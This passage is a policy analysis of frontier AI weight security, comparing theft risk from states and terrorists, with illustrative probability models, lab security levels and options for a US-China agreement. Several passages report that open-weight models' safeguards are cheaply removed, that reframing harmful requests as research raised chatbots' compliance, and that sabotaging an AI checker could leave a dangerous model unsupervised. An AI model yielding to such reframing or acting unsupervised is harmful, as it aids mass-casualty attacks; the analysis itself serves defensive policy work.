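A CIA task force later found that the unit's security was "woefully lax" and that the unit had cared more about building tools than protecting them, according to a Washington Post report that Schneier reproduces in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. The task force also wrote that if someone had stolen the tools for a state and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss", in a passage that Senator Ron Wyden's office released in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. If the CIA could miss such a theft, the lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A state that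 had stolen weights might also not notice if someone copied them from it.

In 2025, an advanced set of iPhone hacking tools spread from surveillance and espionage users to criminals in less than a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits, parts of which Google first saw in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the kit on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not know how the kit spread, but suspects a market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify found similarities to earlier tools from developers linked to the US government, though these similarities do not prove where the kit came from.

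### How weights differ from hacking tools

A state may find it easier to keep weights secret than to keep hacking tools secret. An attacker has to send a hacking tool to the target's computers, where the target may capture and study it. A state can run a stolen model on its own machines without sending its targets a copy. Weights are also far larger than a toolkit small enough to email, although a single portable drive can hold a terabyte.

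A leak also does not necessarily reach terrorists. Investigators traced the NSA's tools to state services and criminals, but did not identify a terrorist group among the users. A criminal who obtained a model's weights might prefer to keep them and sell access to the model. If someone published the weights, though, terrorists could download them.

The damage from a leaked model would be harder to repair than the damage from a leaked hacking tool. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and Coruna does not work on the latest iPhone software, but no such fix can stop a copied model from working. Peter Williams, the defence contractor's executive who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, had contracts that included periodic payments for support, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Someone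 who bought stolen weights could keep using them without the seller's help.

### Some rough numbers

A simple model shows how much the second-hand route could matter. Let d be the chance that terrorists steal the weights directly from the lab, s the chance that a state steals them, and r the chance that a state's stolen copy then reaches terrorists. The terrorists fail only if both routes fail. The direct route fails with probability 1 − d, and the second-hand route with probability 1 − s·r. The chance that terrorists obtain the weights is therefore:

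P = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − s·r)

Suppose that SL3 holds d to 2 percent, that a state has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights (s), and that r is 10 percent. Then P is about 6.9 percent, mostly from the second-hand route. If upper-tier security cut s to 5 percent, P would fall to about 2.5 percent. All these values are illustrative. The table keeps d at 2 percent and varies s and r.

| Chance that a state steals the weights (s) | r = 1% | r = 4% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
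|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.9% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Lower-tier protection can help a lot even if states can still steal the weights. If poor security raised d to 20 percent and the other values stayed at 50 and 10 percent, P would be 24 percent. Moving that lab to SL3 would cut P by about 17 percentage points, and adding upper-tier protection would cut it by only about four more. SL3 might help more than this, because its controls would also stop some spies.

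Whether SL3 is enough depends on how much risk the two governments would accept. If they would accept 5 percent and d is 2 percent, s·r can be at most about 3 percent. SL3 is then sufficient if r is no more than about 6 percent with s at 50 percent, or about 3 percent if a state is certain to steal the weights. If the governments would accept only 3 percent, r could be no more than about 2 percent with s at 50 percent. If they would accept only 1 percent, a lab with d at 2 percent would exceed that limit however well the spies protected their copy.

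The formula assumes that the two routes are independent, which they may not be. For example, a lab with a weak supplier is more exposed to both terrorists and states. But with d at 2 percent and s·r at 5 percent, P is between 5 and 7 percent however the routes are related, so this assumption matters much less than the guess for r.

The number of states that steal a copy matters more. If three states each had a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights and a 10 percent chance of then losing them to terrorists, P would be about 16 percent, assuming the thefts and losses were independent. Securing labs to SL4 and no further would therefore reduce the second-hand risk even if the best intelligence services could still steal whatever they wanted, because it would shut out many other services, some of which may guard their secrets less well than the NSA does.

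The NSA and CIA leaks are a reason not to assume that r is close to zero, but they are only two cases, and people remember agencies that lost their tools better than agencies that did not. A 2 percent chance of loss each year adds up to almost 10 percent over five years, but by then the stolen model may be no better than one that terrorists could download.

### What terrorists can get without a theft

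Even perfect lab security would not keep terrorists away from capable AI, mainly because of open-weight models. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. The gap may be smaller in biology. In OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well.

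The gap can still be considerable. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights that same month.

Removing an open-weight model's safeguards can be cheap. In 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1 percent. Removing safeguards gets harder as models get larger, and it can make them less capable, but researchers have also done it to Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

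These models also spread across borders, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could stop that alone. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that 41 percent of the models people download from Hugging Face, a large American site for sharing them, come from Chinese companies, even though the site is banned in China.

Lab security might matter little over a longer period if the formula also accounts for open weights. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone publishes an equally dangerous model within a year. The chance that terrorists get the stolen model or an equivalent is then about 53 percent with SL3 and 51 percent with upper-tier security. Keeping the original secret makes much more difference in the first few months after a lab finishes a new model, before anyone publishes an equivalent.

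A state that stole weights may often take longer than those few months to lose them. WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's tools more than ten months after Schulte took them. If stolen weights took that long to reach terrorists, and AISI's estimate held, open-weight models would by then be roughly as capable at hacking as the stolen model. Theft from a state would matter most if the state lost the weights quickly, or if companies stopped publishing models with the most dangerous abilities.

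A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a firm built those abilities into an open-weight model, terrorists could use them too.

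Terrorists may not need the weights if a public chatbot will help them. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave useful help, beyond what a web search offers, with building weapons or preparing attacks meant to kill many people. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, from causing harm to research, the models' compliance rate rose from 17 to 42 percent. Two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

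The testers sent each request only once, so a persistent user could probably get more. But the benchmark grades text, and a useful answer is still far from a successful attack. The results also differed greatly between models, and one open-weight model, Falcon3, was among the two safest. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that safeguards vary widely in strength between companies, so someone refused by one model could try another.

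### What hardware would a terrorist group need?

A group that obtained a frontier model's weights would still need machines with enough memory to run it. AI companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, gives some idea. At four bits each, those weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten could barely hold the weights, with almost no room for the calculations. Two standard servers with eight chips each would be enough.

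Buying those servers would cost several hundred thousand dollars, but a group could rent them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use. That is far below the $1 million that RAND allows for an OC3 operation. A small group asking occasional questions would need much less time, while one using the model to hack many targets at once would need more machines.

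Skill may be a bigger obstacle than money. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and concludes that the risk from them is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A stolen closed model would be even harder to run. Open-weight models usually come with instructions and software that works on common chips, but a thief with only the weights might have to write that software from scratch. Renting computing power also risks exposure, since a cloud company may check who its customers are.

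If a group's chance of getting the weights, P, is 6.9 percent, and it would then have a 50 percent chance of being able to run them, its chance of getting a working model is about 3.5 percent. But only one person with enough skill and hardware has to get the model working. That person could then sell access online from a country that tolerates it, and a terrorist group could use the model through an account.

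## What would intelligence agencies keep if cooperation stopped at the lower tier?

Under an agreement at SL3, intelligence agencies would lose some of their easiest ways into a rival's labs, a few secret software flaws and almost none of their expertise. They might not keep the rest, though, because labs are already hardening themselves against spies without a treaty, and AI is finding flaws that an agency might have hoped to use for years.

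### What each line would cost

Officials use "equities" to mean the sources, methods and tools an agency wants to protect. Three matter here: access to a rival's labs, undisclosed flaws and the tools that exploit them, and knowledge of how the best services attack and defend. The table gives estimates, based on RAND's benchmarks, of what an agency would lose at each line. It splits access in two because stealing a model and following a lab's progress take different methods.

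| | Line after SL3 | Line after SL4 | SL5 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a rival's weights | Lone recruits and simple hacks | Most routine operations | Most top-priority operations too, if SL5 works |
| Following a rival's progress | Some recruits and hacked accounts | Much of what it gets from the lab's networks | Most of what it gets from networks, but not from conversation |
| Undisclosed flaws and tools | A flaw now and then, when a lab catches it in use | More, because labs search for flaws themselves | More still, perhaps with the rival government's help |
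| Knowledge of attack and defence | Almost nothing | What former officers teach the labs | Government methods, warnings and protective hardware |

If cooperation stopped after SL4, agencies would lose a lot of access because SL4 defences would stop most routine operations. Each leading cyber power can run more than 100 of these a year. RAND cites leaked documents showing that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Suppose an agency aims ten routine operations a year at labs with SL3 defences, and each has a 30 percent chance of getting the weights. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds in about 97 percent of years. Most such attempts would fail against SL4 labs. To have a good chance, the agency would need to use one of its few top-priority operations, and the people running it could not work on anything else.

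Agencies could more easily keep their ability to follow a rival's progress. A spy who wants to know how close a lab is to automating its research needs only a document, a chat message or a talkative engineer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal secret techniques and describe separate protections for those techniques, which an agreement about weights would not require. But some SL3 controls protect everything on a lab's network, so agencies would still learn less than they do now.

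SL3 makes it riskier for a government to use the software flaws it knows about, though it does not oblige the government to report them. RAND's SL3 lab sets up honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders, and frequently checks whether someone has already broken in. If the lab catches an attack and tells the software's maker, the agency loses that flaw against all its other targets, since labs use many of the same phones and operating systems as everyone else. States reuse flaws across many operations to save money, so an agency that lost one at an AI lab might also lose its ability to spy on a missile programme. It might decide not to risk its best flaws on labs. At SL4 the lab's own staff look for zero-days, so the agency could lose flaws it had never used there.

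Labs can reach SL3 with very little secret expertise. RAND's benchmark for SL3 relies on published American standards, including NIST SP 800-171, which defence contractors follow, and a guide from the cybersecurity agency CISA. The guide explains how to check every user and device instead of trusting whatever is inside the network. Anyone in any country can read both documents. SL4 also uses public standards, but its security staff need experience with foreign intelligence services, and many people with that experience got it in government.

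Reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Under Nevo's plan, the NSA would attack the labs to test them and help give them better techniques for finding flaws in finished programs. Intelligence agencies would send regular and emergency warnings about plots to steal or sabotage models, and key employees would get security clearances faster so that they could read them. Each warning would reveal something about what an agency can see to people outside government, and to any rival with a source in the lab. Neither government would have to teach the other's labs, though each might have to reveal something to show that its own labs complied.

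### The case for leaving rivals some access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state that built and controlled a superintelligent AI could dominate its rivals, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

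*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of state responses to a dangerous AI project. The first step is spying on a lab's messages, devices and offices, because a state has to find a project before it can disable it. According to the paper, spying on most AI companies takes only a zero-day in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The next step is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often, and the paper includes stealing weights here too. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities.

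A rival's ability to stop a bid for dominance depends heavily on spying. In a made-up example, a rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing the bid in time and an 80 percent chance of then stopping it, so the bid fails 72 percent of the time. If better security cuts the chance of noticing to 30 percent, the bid fails only 24 percent of the time, and a government might well think it worth trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues would set protection close to the proposal's SL3 line. They want labs to keep weights from well-resourced terrorist organisations and from insiders who would leak them out of conviction. They call security that could stop a superpower "implausible". It could take years of extreme effort, and American companies would lose much of their talent. More than a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a clearance.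 The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. A rival might also see the effort as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack sooner.

However, they recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centres, for example by burying them, not agreements to keep cybersecurity weak. They base this on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Some of their advice would even make spying harder, including stricter vetting of employees and sharing government intelligence with labs. They also suggest that companies announce, truthfully or not, that they have hidden backdoors in their models' weights, so that a state that stole a model could never be sure it was safe to use.

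### Does deterrence require letting rivals steal weights?

Under the deterrence argument, states have a reason to leave each other able to watch and disrupt AI projects, but much less reason to leave weights open to theft. A state can ruin a training run without copying terabytes of data out of the building. SL5 limits outgoing data very tightly, but training models requires large amounts of outside data, and an attacker can corrupt some of it. Isolation doesn't rule out sabotage either. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reached a plant with no internet connection. Two governments could therefore protect weights well above SL3 and still have ways to disrupt each other's projects, although it would be harder to tell which projects to disrupt.

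Sabotage can also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Labs increasingly use one AI to check the work of another, and an attacker who corrupted the checker's training data might leave a dangerous model running unsupervised. Tampering with a well-behaved model could make it behave badly, perhaps after its developers had stopped watching it closely. A saboteur who only slowed training would avoid much of this risk, but would need to understand the project well.

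An older case of espionage meant to balance two powers is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that does not discuss MAIM, describes how Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the project, offered his help to the Soviet Union in 1944. He said he wanted to make sure that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Getting the American plutonium bomb design from two spies reassured the Soviets that it was not an FBI trick, and they copied it for their first bomb. The essay concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the country would have built one within a few years anyway.

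The essay reaches the opposite conclusion to Hall's. A country with a large lead has time to work on safety, but spying shrinks the lead and makes rivals more hostile. People who care about safety may therefore have reason to oppose espionage even if they don't mind which side wins. The essay also warns that secrecy may make AI systems harder to understand, and that countermeasures may backfire if they drive scientists out of conscientious projects. The bomb is only one case, and a finished AI model is much easier to copy than a bomb, which also needed plutonium. Theft could therefore erase a lead in AI faster than it did in the 1940s.

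Deterrence of this kind also works only if both sides are exposed. Outsiders know little about how well Chinese labs protect their unreleased models. If those labs were much harder to spy on, leaving American labs open would let China see American projects and give Washington nothing in return.

An agency that suddenly loses its source in a lab may also be unable to tell whether the lab has tightened its security against criminals or the government is hiding a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections as well, so that states need not depend on espionage alone. If two governments published the SL3 controls they were adopting, each would at least know why it had lost some of its sources.

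### The case for shutting the rival out

In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner treats China as the main danger and terrorists and rogue states as a further reason for security. He worries most about a theft just as a lab finishes a model that can do AI research by itself. China could use copies of the model to speed up its own research, erasing any American lead. A lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make its systems safe, but if the lead were only a month or two, both countries would be tempted to skip precautions.

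Aschenbrenner thinks protecting secret techniques is even more urgent than protecting weights, and estimates that stealing them would help China as much as having at least ten times the computing power. He assumes that better techniques make the same computing power roughly three times as effective each year, so a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress. An agreement that covered only weights would still leave intelligence agencies free to steal these techniques.

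Labs might object that heavy security slows research. Aschenbrenner answers that a 10 percent slowdown hurts a company if its competitors don't slow down too, but that the country would be better off advancing at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results than losing everything to a rival. He also notes that some trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

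The two sides disagree more about which security measures are worth taking than about what is possible. Aschenbrenner quotes a security expert's estimate that even after a private crash programme, China would probably still get the weights if it made them its top priority. Cutting the chance below 10 percent would take something like a government project. Hendrycks and colleagues also think companies can't stop a superpower, but they regard the measures a government would need as self-destructive. Aschenbrenner accepts those measures, including clearances, constant monitoring and limits on employees' freedom to leave.

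The drawbacks of top-tier security might be limited to a few models. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes leaving low-risk models unregulated, requiring secrecy for the weights and new methods behind intermediate ones, and requiring cleared staff and government-audited data centres only for the riskiest. Arnold also supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI, and wants the FBI's counterintelligence division to help. Nevo wants SL5 to be available in case it is needed, without every lab running at that level now. Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, wants the government to require labs to do more.

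Aschenbrenner and Arnold assume that the United States is ahead and should stay there. A Chinese strategist who thought China would use a lead more carefully could make the same case for Chinese labs. If both governments acted on it, each would harden its own labs and keep attacking the other's.

An agreement at SL3 sets only a minimum, so a government that wants to shut its rival out can still sign it. That government could meet SL3 and then build towards SL5 at home, and the other side's spies would lose their access without anyone breaking the agreement. To guarantee that access, the agreement would have to set a maximum, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for missile defences, and anyone persuaded by Aschenbrenner would refuse to sign that.

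### Labs are closing doors without a treaty

The NSA said in December 2026 that it was working with American AI labs to defend against foreign intelligence services, which "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

The labs are also hiring people who know how spies work. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, according to Constantin's November summary of a Financial Times investigation. Aristedes Mahairas, its head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

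Labs are changing their buildings too. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separates visitor meeting rooms from private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter.

Some of this is aimed at methods that an SL3 line would mostly leave open, such as placing an agent as a job applicant. Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after they joined. The hires also bring some of the agencies' knowledge of attack and defence into the labs, although former officers must still keep classified methods secret.

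It is too early to say how much these measures achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic still rated no higher than SL3 in December, and a few experienced people alone cannot stop an attacker with many zero-days. But the measures may make recruiting an employee slower and riskier for a foreign service, whatever the two governments sign.

Some models could also get stricter protection before a whole lab reaches SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that very secure sites for running models can be built today with proven technology. Because these sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use. A foreign service would lose access to a model there only if the lab kept no less secure copy elsewhere.

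### How long can an agency keep a flaw secret?

Secret flaws may be the first of the three equities to lose their value. News emerged in early December that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that encrypts information online (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses*, 2026). The companies said the public faced no immediate threat but recommended a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist quantum computers (Johnson, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, 2026).

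If an Axios report is right, the NSA had known for months that something like this was coming. According to the summary in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately.

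A weakness in encryption is useful to an eavesdropper only while targets still rely on that encryption. Nobody has shown that an agency already knew of these weaknesses. But any agency that did can no longer control how long they stay useful, because two companies found weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. The weaknesses will lose their usefulness gradually. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and changing the encryption now won't protect what they have collected.

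AI also gives agencies a way to replace the flaws they lose. According to the Axios report, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, though the NSA told Axios that it is "not slowing down advances in technology". An agency that could use the best models before anyone else could look for new flaws before software makers fixed them. Each flaw might not last as long, but the agency could find more of them.

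An intelligence service without that early access would fall behind, which would give it another reason to steal a model. Constantin writes that American officials fear China could take the labs' work and use it to break encryption. A foreign agency that lost its way into the labs could therefore also find it harder to replace the software flaws it exploits.

Human sources and legal powers should last longer. Using AI to patch software does not remove an engineer who has spent years earning a lab's trust, and a state can still order companies on its own territory to cooperate. Expertise also lasts if an agency keeps developing it, although each government that helps its labs towards SL5 gives some of it away.

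An SL3 agreement would probably deny China's intelligence services little access beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic were already trying to block. Those services would lose more under an agreement that required labs to keep improving their security as attackers improved. American services might lose more or less than Chinese ones under an SL3 agreement, depending on how far China's labs are from SL3 and whether its government would have tightened their security anyway.

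## Could two rival states write and keep such an agreement?

The United States and China could probably write an agreement at SL3 and mostly keep it, because each already wants its own labs safe from criminals. But the agreement could not guarantee either side's spies any access. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly proposed one, though their talks had produced a hotline, plans to compare testing methods and an understanding about military AI.

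### What the talks have covered

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is the official statement on the talks that comes closest to the proposal. But Bessent did not say whether he meant stopping groups from stealing models, downloading them or opening accounts under false names. The Reuters report carried by TechCentral describes the aim as keeping bad actors from "exploiting" the most powerful models, which could equally mean misuse or theft.

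The official texts then omitted the protocol. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

By September the Americans were more interested in cyberattacks. They suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and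 incident channel*, but it said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI. If the two sides can't agree on a name for the technology, they may also struggle to agree on what counts as a secure lab.

Each government would want the other to report a theft of weights by a gang. But the victim might hesitate, because it may not know whether the thief was a gang or the other government. If the other government was guilty, reporting the theft would reveal that the victim had noticed it.

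In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how that would work. Trump and Xi were due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

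Neither the published passages on AI nor the Brookings and Tsinghua essays mention lab security or any level of it, though one contributor to the essays, Zheng Lefeng, comes close in principle. Zheng wants the two countries to keep non-state groups away from the most dangerous capabilities and "enabling inputs" without limiting each other's AI development. The model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which each government regulates the institutions on its own territory. An SL3 agreement could work the same way.

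The analyst Paul Triolo explicitly lists model theft among the subjects on which the governments could draw red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander think such red lines are too much to hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts to hold regular talks without trading concessions, though their proposed topics include techniques that "harden attack surfaces". They point to a 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country's policy depended on the other's, and the leaders negotiated only when and how to announce it.

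An SL3 agreement could take the same form, with each government announcing that its own labs must meet the standard. That would also suit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who says dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### Three ways to write the line

The two governments could define the agreed level of security as a list of controls, a description of the attackers a lab must stop, or a test that a lab must pass.

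| | List of controls | Named attacker | Red-team test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample clause | At most 20 people may copy the weights | Labs must stop criminal gangs, terrorists and lone insiders | Ten professionals with six months and $1 million must fail to take the weights |
| What compliance proves | The lab has the controls | Someone judged the defences good enough | One capable team failed |
| How it ages | Badly, unless the parties keep revising it | The words last, but their meaning shifts as attackers improve | Well, if testers use current tools |
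| What a check exposes | Procedures, and perhaps who has access | Little, or as much evidence as the lab chooses to give | A way in, whenever the testers succeed |

A list of required security measures is the easiest kind of agreement to check, but a company can pass the check and still be breached. The payment-card industry requires shops to follow a detailed security standard, and the American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's password began taking the details of 40 million cards. The card industry updates its list every few years, but two rival governments would have to negotiate each update.

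It also matters who checks compliance. From the end of 2017, American defence contractors had to follow NIST SP 800-171, one of the standards behind RAND's SL3, but the Pentagon relied mostly on their own reports that they were doing so. Its inspector general found in 2019 that the contractors it examined did not follow the standard consistently. In November 2025 the Pentagon began phasing in a certification scheme, with outside assessors for the more sensitive work. Beijing would have even less reason to trust an American lab's account of its own security. But an inspector who confirms that only 20 people can copy the weights may also learn which 20 to recruit, so any foreign inspector should see how many people have access but not their names.

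For decades, owners of American nuclear power plants have had to defend them against a "design basis threat", a set of attackers, including insiders, described by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under a 1967 rule, they do not have to defend against "an enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. This division is very close to the proposed line between criminals and states. It works partly because the armed forces are responsible for everything above the line, but no equivalent force yet defends AI labs against foreign intelligence services.

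OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already accepted a clause like this by signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the final version, published in July 2025, each company states which attackers it means to stop, and these must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. A draft from that March had called for companies to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final version dropped the level.

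Diplomats may prefer vague wording in such an agreement. In 2004 the United States and China both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors through "appropriate effective" measures. The resolution has lasted more than 20 years, and governments still disagree about what counts as appropriate.

The vagueness becomes a problem after a theft. If a gang steals the weights, the lab can say that the gang was unusually good, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. RAND's definition of OC3 would help because it gives numbers for people, time and money, but investigators would still have to work out how much of each an unknown attacker had used.

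### What a test would prove

Testing by a red team, a group of attackers hired by the defender, comes closest to measuring whether the agreement achieves its purpose. The team would have the resources of an OC3 attacker, and some members would start with an ordinary employee's access because OC3 includes insiders.

A single test proves less than it seems to. If such a team has a chance p of succeeding, a lab passes n independent tests in a row with probability:

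(1 − p)ⁿ

A lab that such a team could beat half the time would still have a 50 percent chance of passing a single test. To be 95 percent confident that the team's chance of success is below 20 percent, RAND's lowest band, a lab would have to pass 14 tests in a row, since 0.8 to the power of 14 is about 4 percent. A large lab could afford 14 tests at up to $1 million each. But at six months per test, they would take seven years if run one after another, and both the lab and its attackers would have changed long before the end.

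Testers can save time by starting with some access, such as to an employee's laptop, and by attacking each layer of defence separately. They may offer a fake bribe but, unlike a gang, can't threaten an engineer's family, so a pass is only weak evidence that a lab could resist extortion.

EU banking rules offer a model for checking such tests without revealing much. Under a law that has applied since January 2025, larger banks must undergo realistic test attacks on their live systems at least every three years. The bank's supervisor then certifies that the test followed the rules, and supervisors in other EU countries can accept the certificate without repeating the test. The United States and China could exchange similar certificates but withhold the full reports, since a report on a successful break-in would show the other side's spies how to get in.

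Each government would then have to trust the other's testers, who might go easy on a national champion. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in 2004, when it hired Wackenhut, the security company that supplied the guards at nearly half of its power plants, to supply the mock attackers for exercises at the plants.

As AI makes gangs more capable, a lab would have to keep strengthening its defences to pass the test, and might eventually need SL4. An intelligence service that had accepted the agreement to keep its access would then gradually lose that access. A fixed list of defences would preserve more of the service's access, but would let gangs catch up.

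A mixture of listed rules and regular testing would probably work best. The agreement would list the few rules that stay useful over time, such as limits on copies and on the number of people with access, and each government would regularly test its own labs to cover the rest.

### A floor or a ceiling?

An agreement could make SL3 either the minimum security level, which would let labs go higher, or the maximum, which would forbid it. Only a maximum could guarantee that each side's spies kept their access.

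A simple game shows why a state bound by a security floor might exceed it. In these illustrative scores, both states get zero if both stop at SL3. A state gains 10 points by keeping the rival's spies out of its labs, loses 10 if it can no longer access the rival's labs, and loses 4 for adopting upper-tier security. Each cell lists State A's score first, then State B's.

| | B stops at SL3 | B goes higher |
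|---|---|---|
| A stops at SL3 | 0, 0 | −10, 6 |
| A goes higher | 6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each state does better by choosing higher security, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up at −4, having paid for security that gives neither an advantage. On these numbers, both would gain from a ceiling on security if they could enforce one.

But the two countries are in different positions. Suppose the leader in AI still gains 10 by keeping spies out but values its own access at only 3, because there is less for it to steal. If both sides go above SL3, it gets 3 (10 − 4 − 3), which is better than the zero it gets under a ceiling, so it has no interest in one. For a follower with these values reversed, keeping spies out is worth only 3, less than the 4 that upper-tier security costs. The follower would stop at SL3 and still lose its access to the leader's labs, so it would want a ceiling, but the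 leader would refuse.

The United States looks more like the leader in this example than China does. Bessent calls the American lead the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open, which leaves American spies less to steal. The example's numbers are invented. Neither country can build SL5 yet, so a state that wanted stronger security could not reach that level immediately.

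A ceiling on lab security would be hard to accept even between equals, because each government would have to order its own companies to leave flaws unrepaired so that foreign spies could get in. It would be just as hard to verify. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at first limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors each, and the two sides could use satellites to count launchers and radars. Satellite images can't show whether a lab has patched its software, and the surest way to confirm that a lab was still vulnerable would be to break into it.

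A floor depends much less on verification, because a government that let its labs fall below SL3 would expose itself to criminals. Neglect is therefore a bigger danger than deliberate cheating. Labs are racing and security slows them down, so a government might sign the agreement and then fail to press its companies to meet it.

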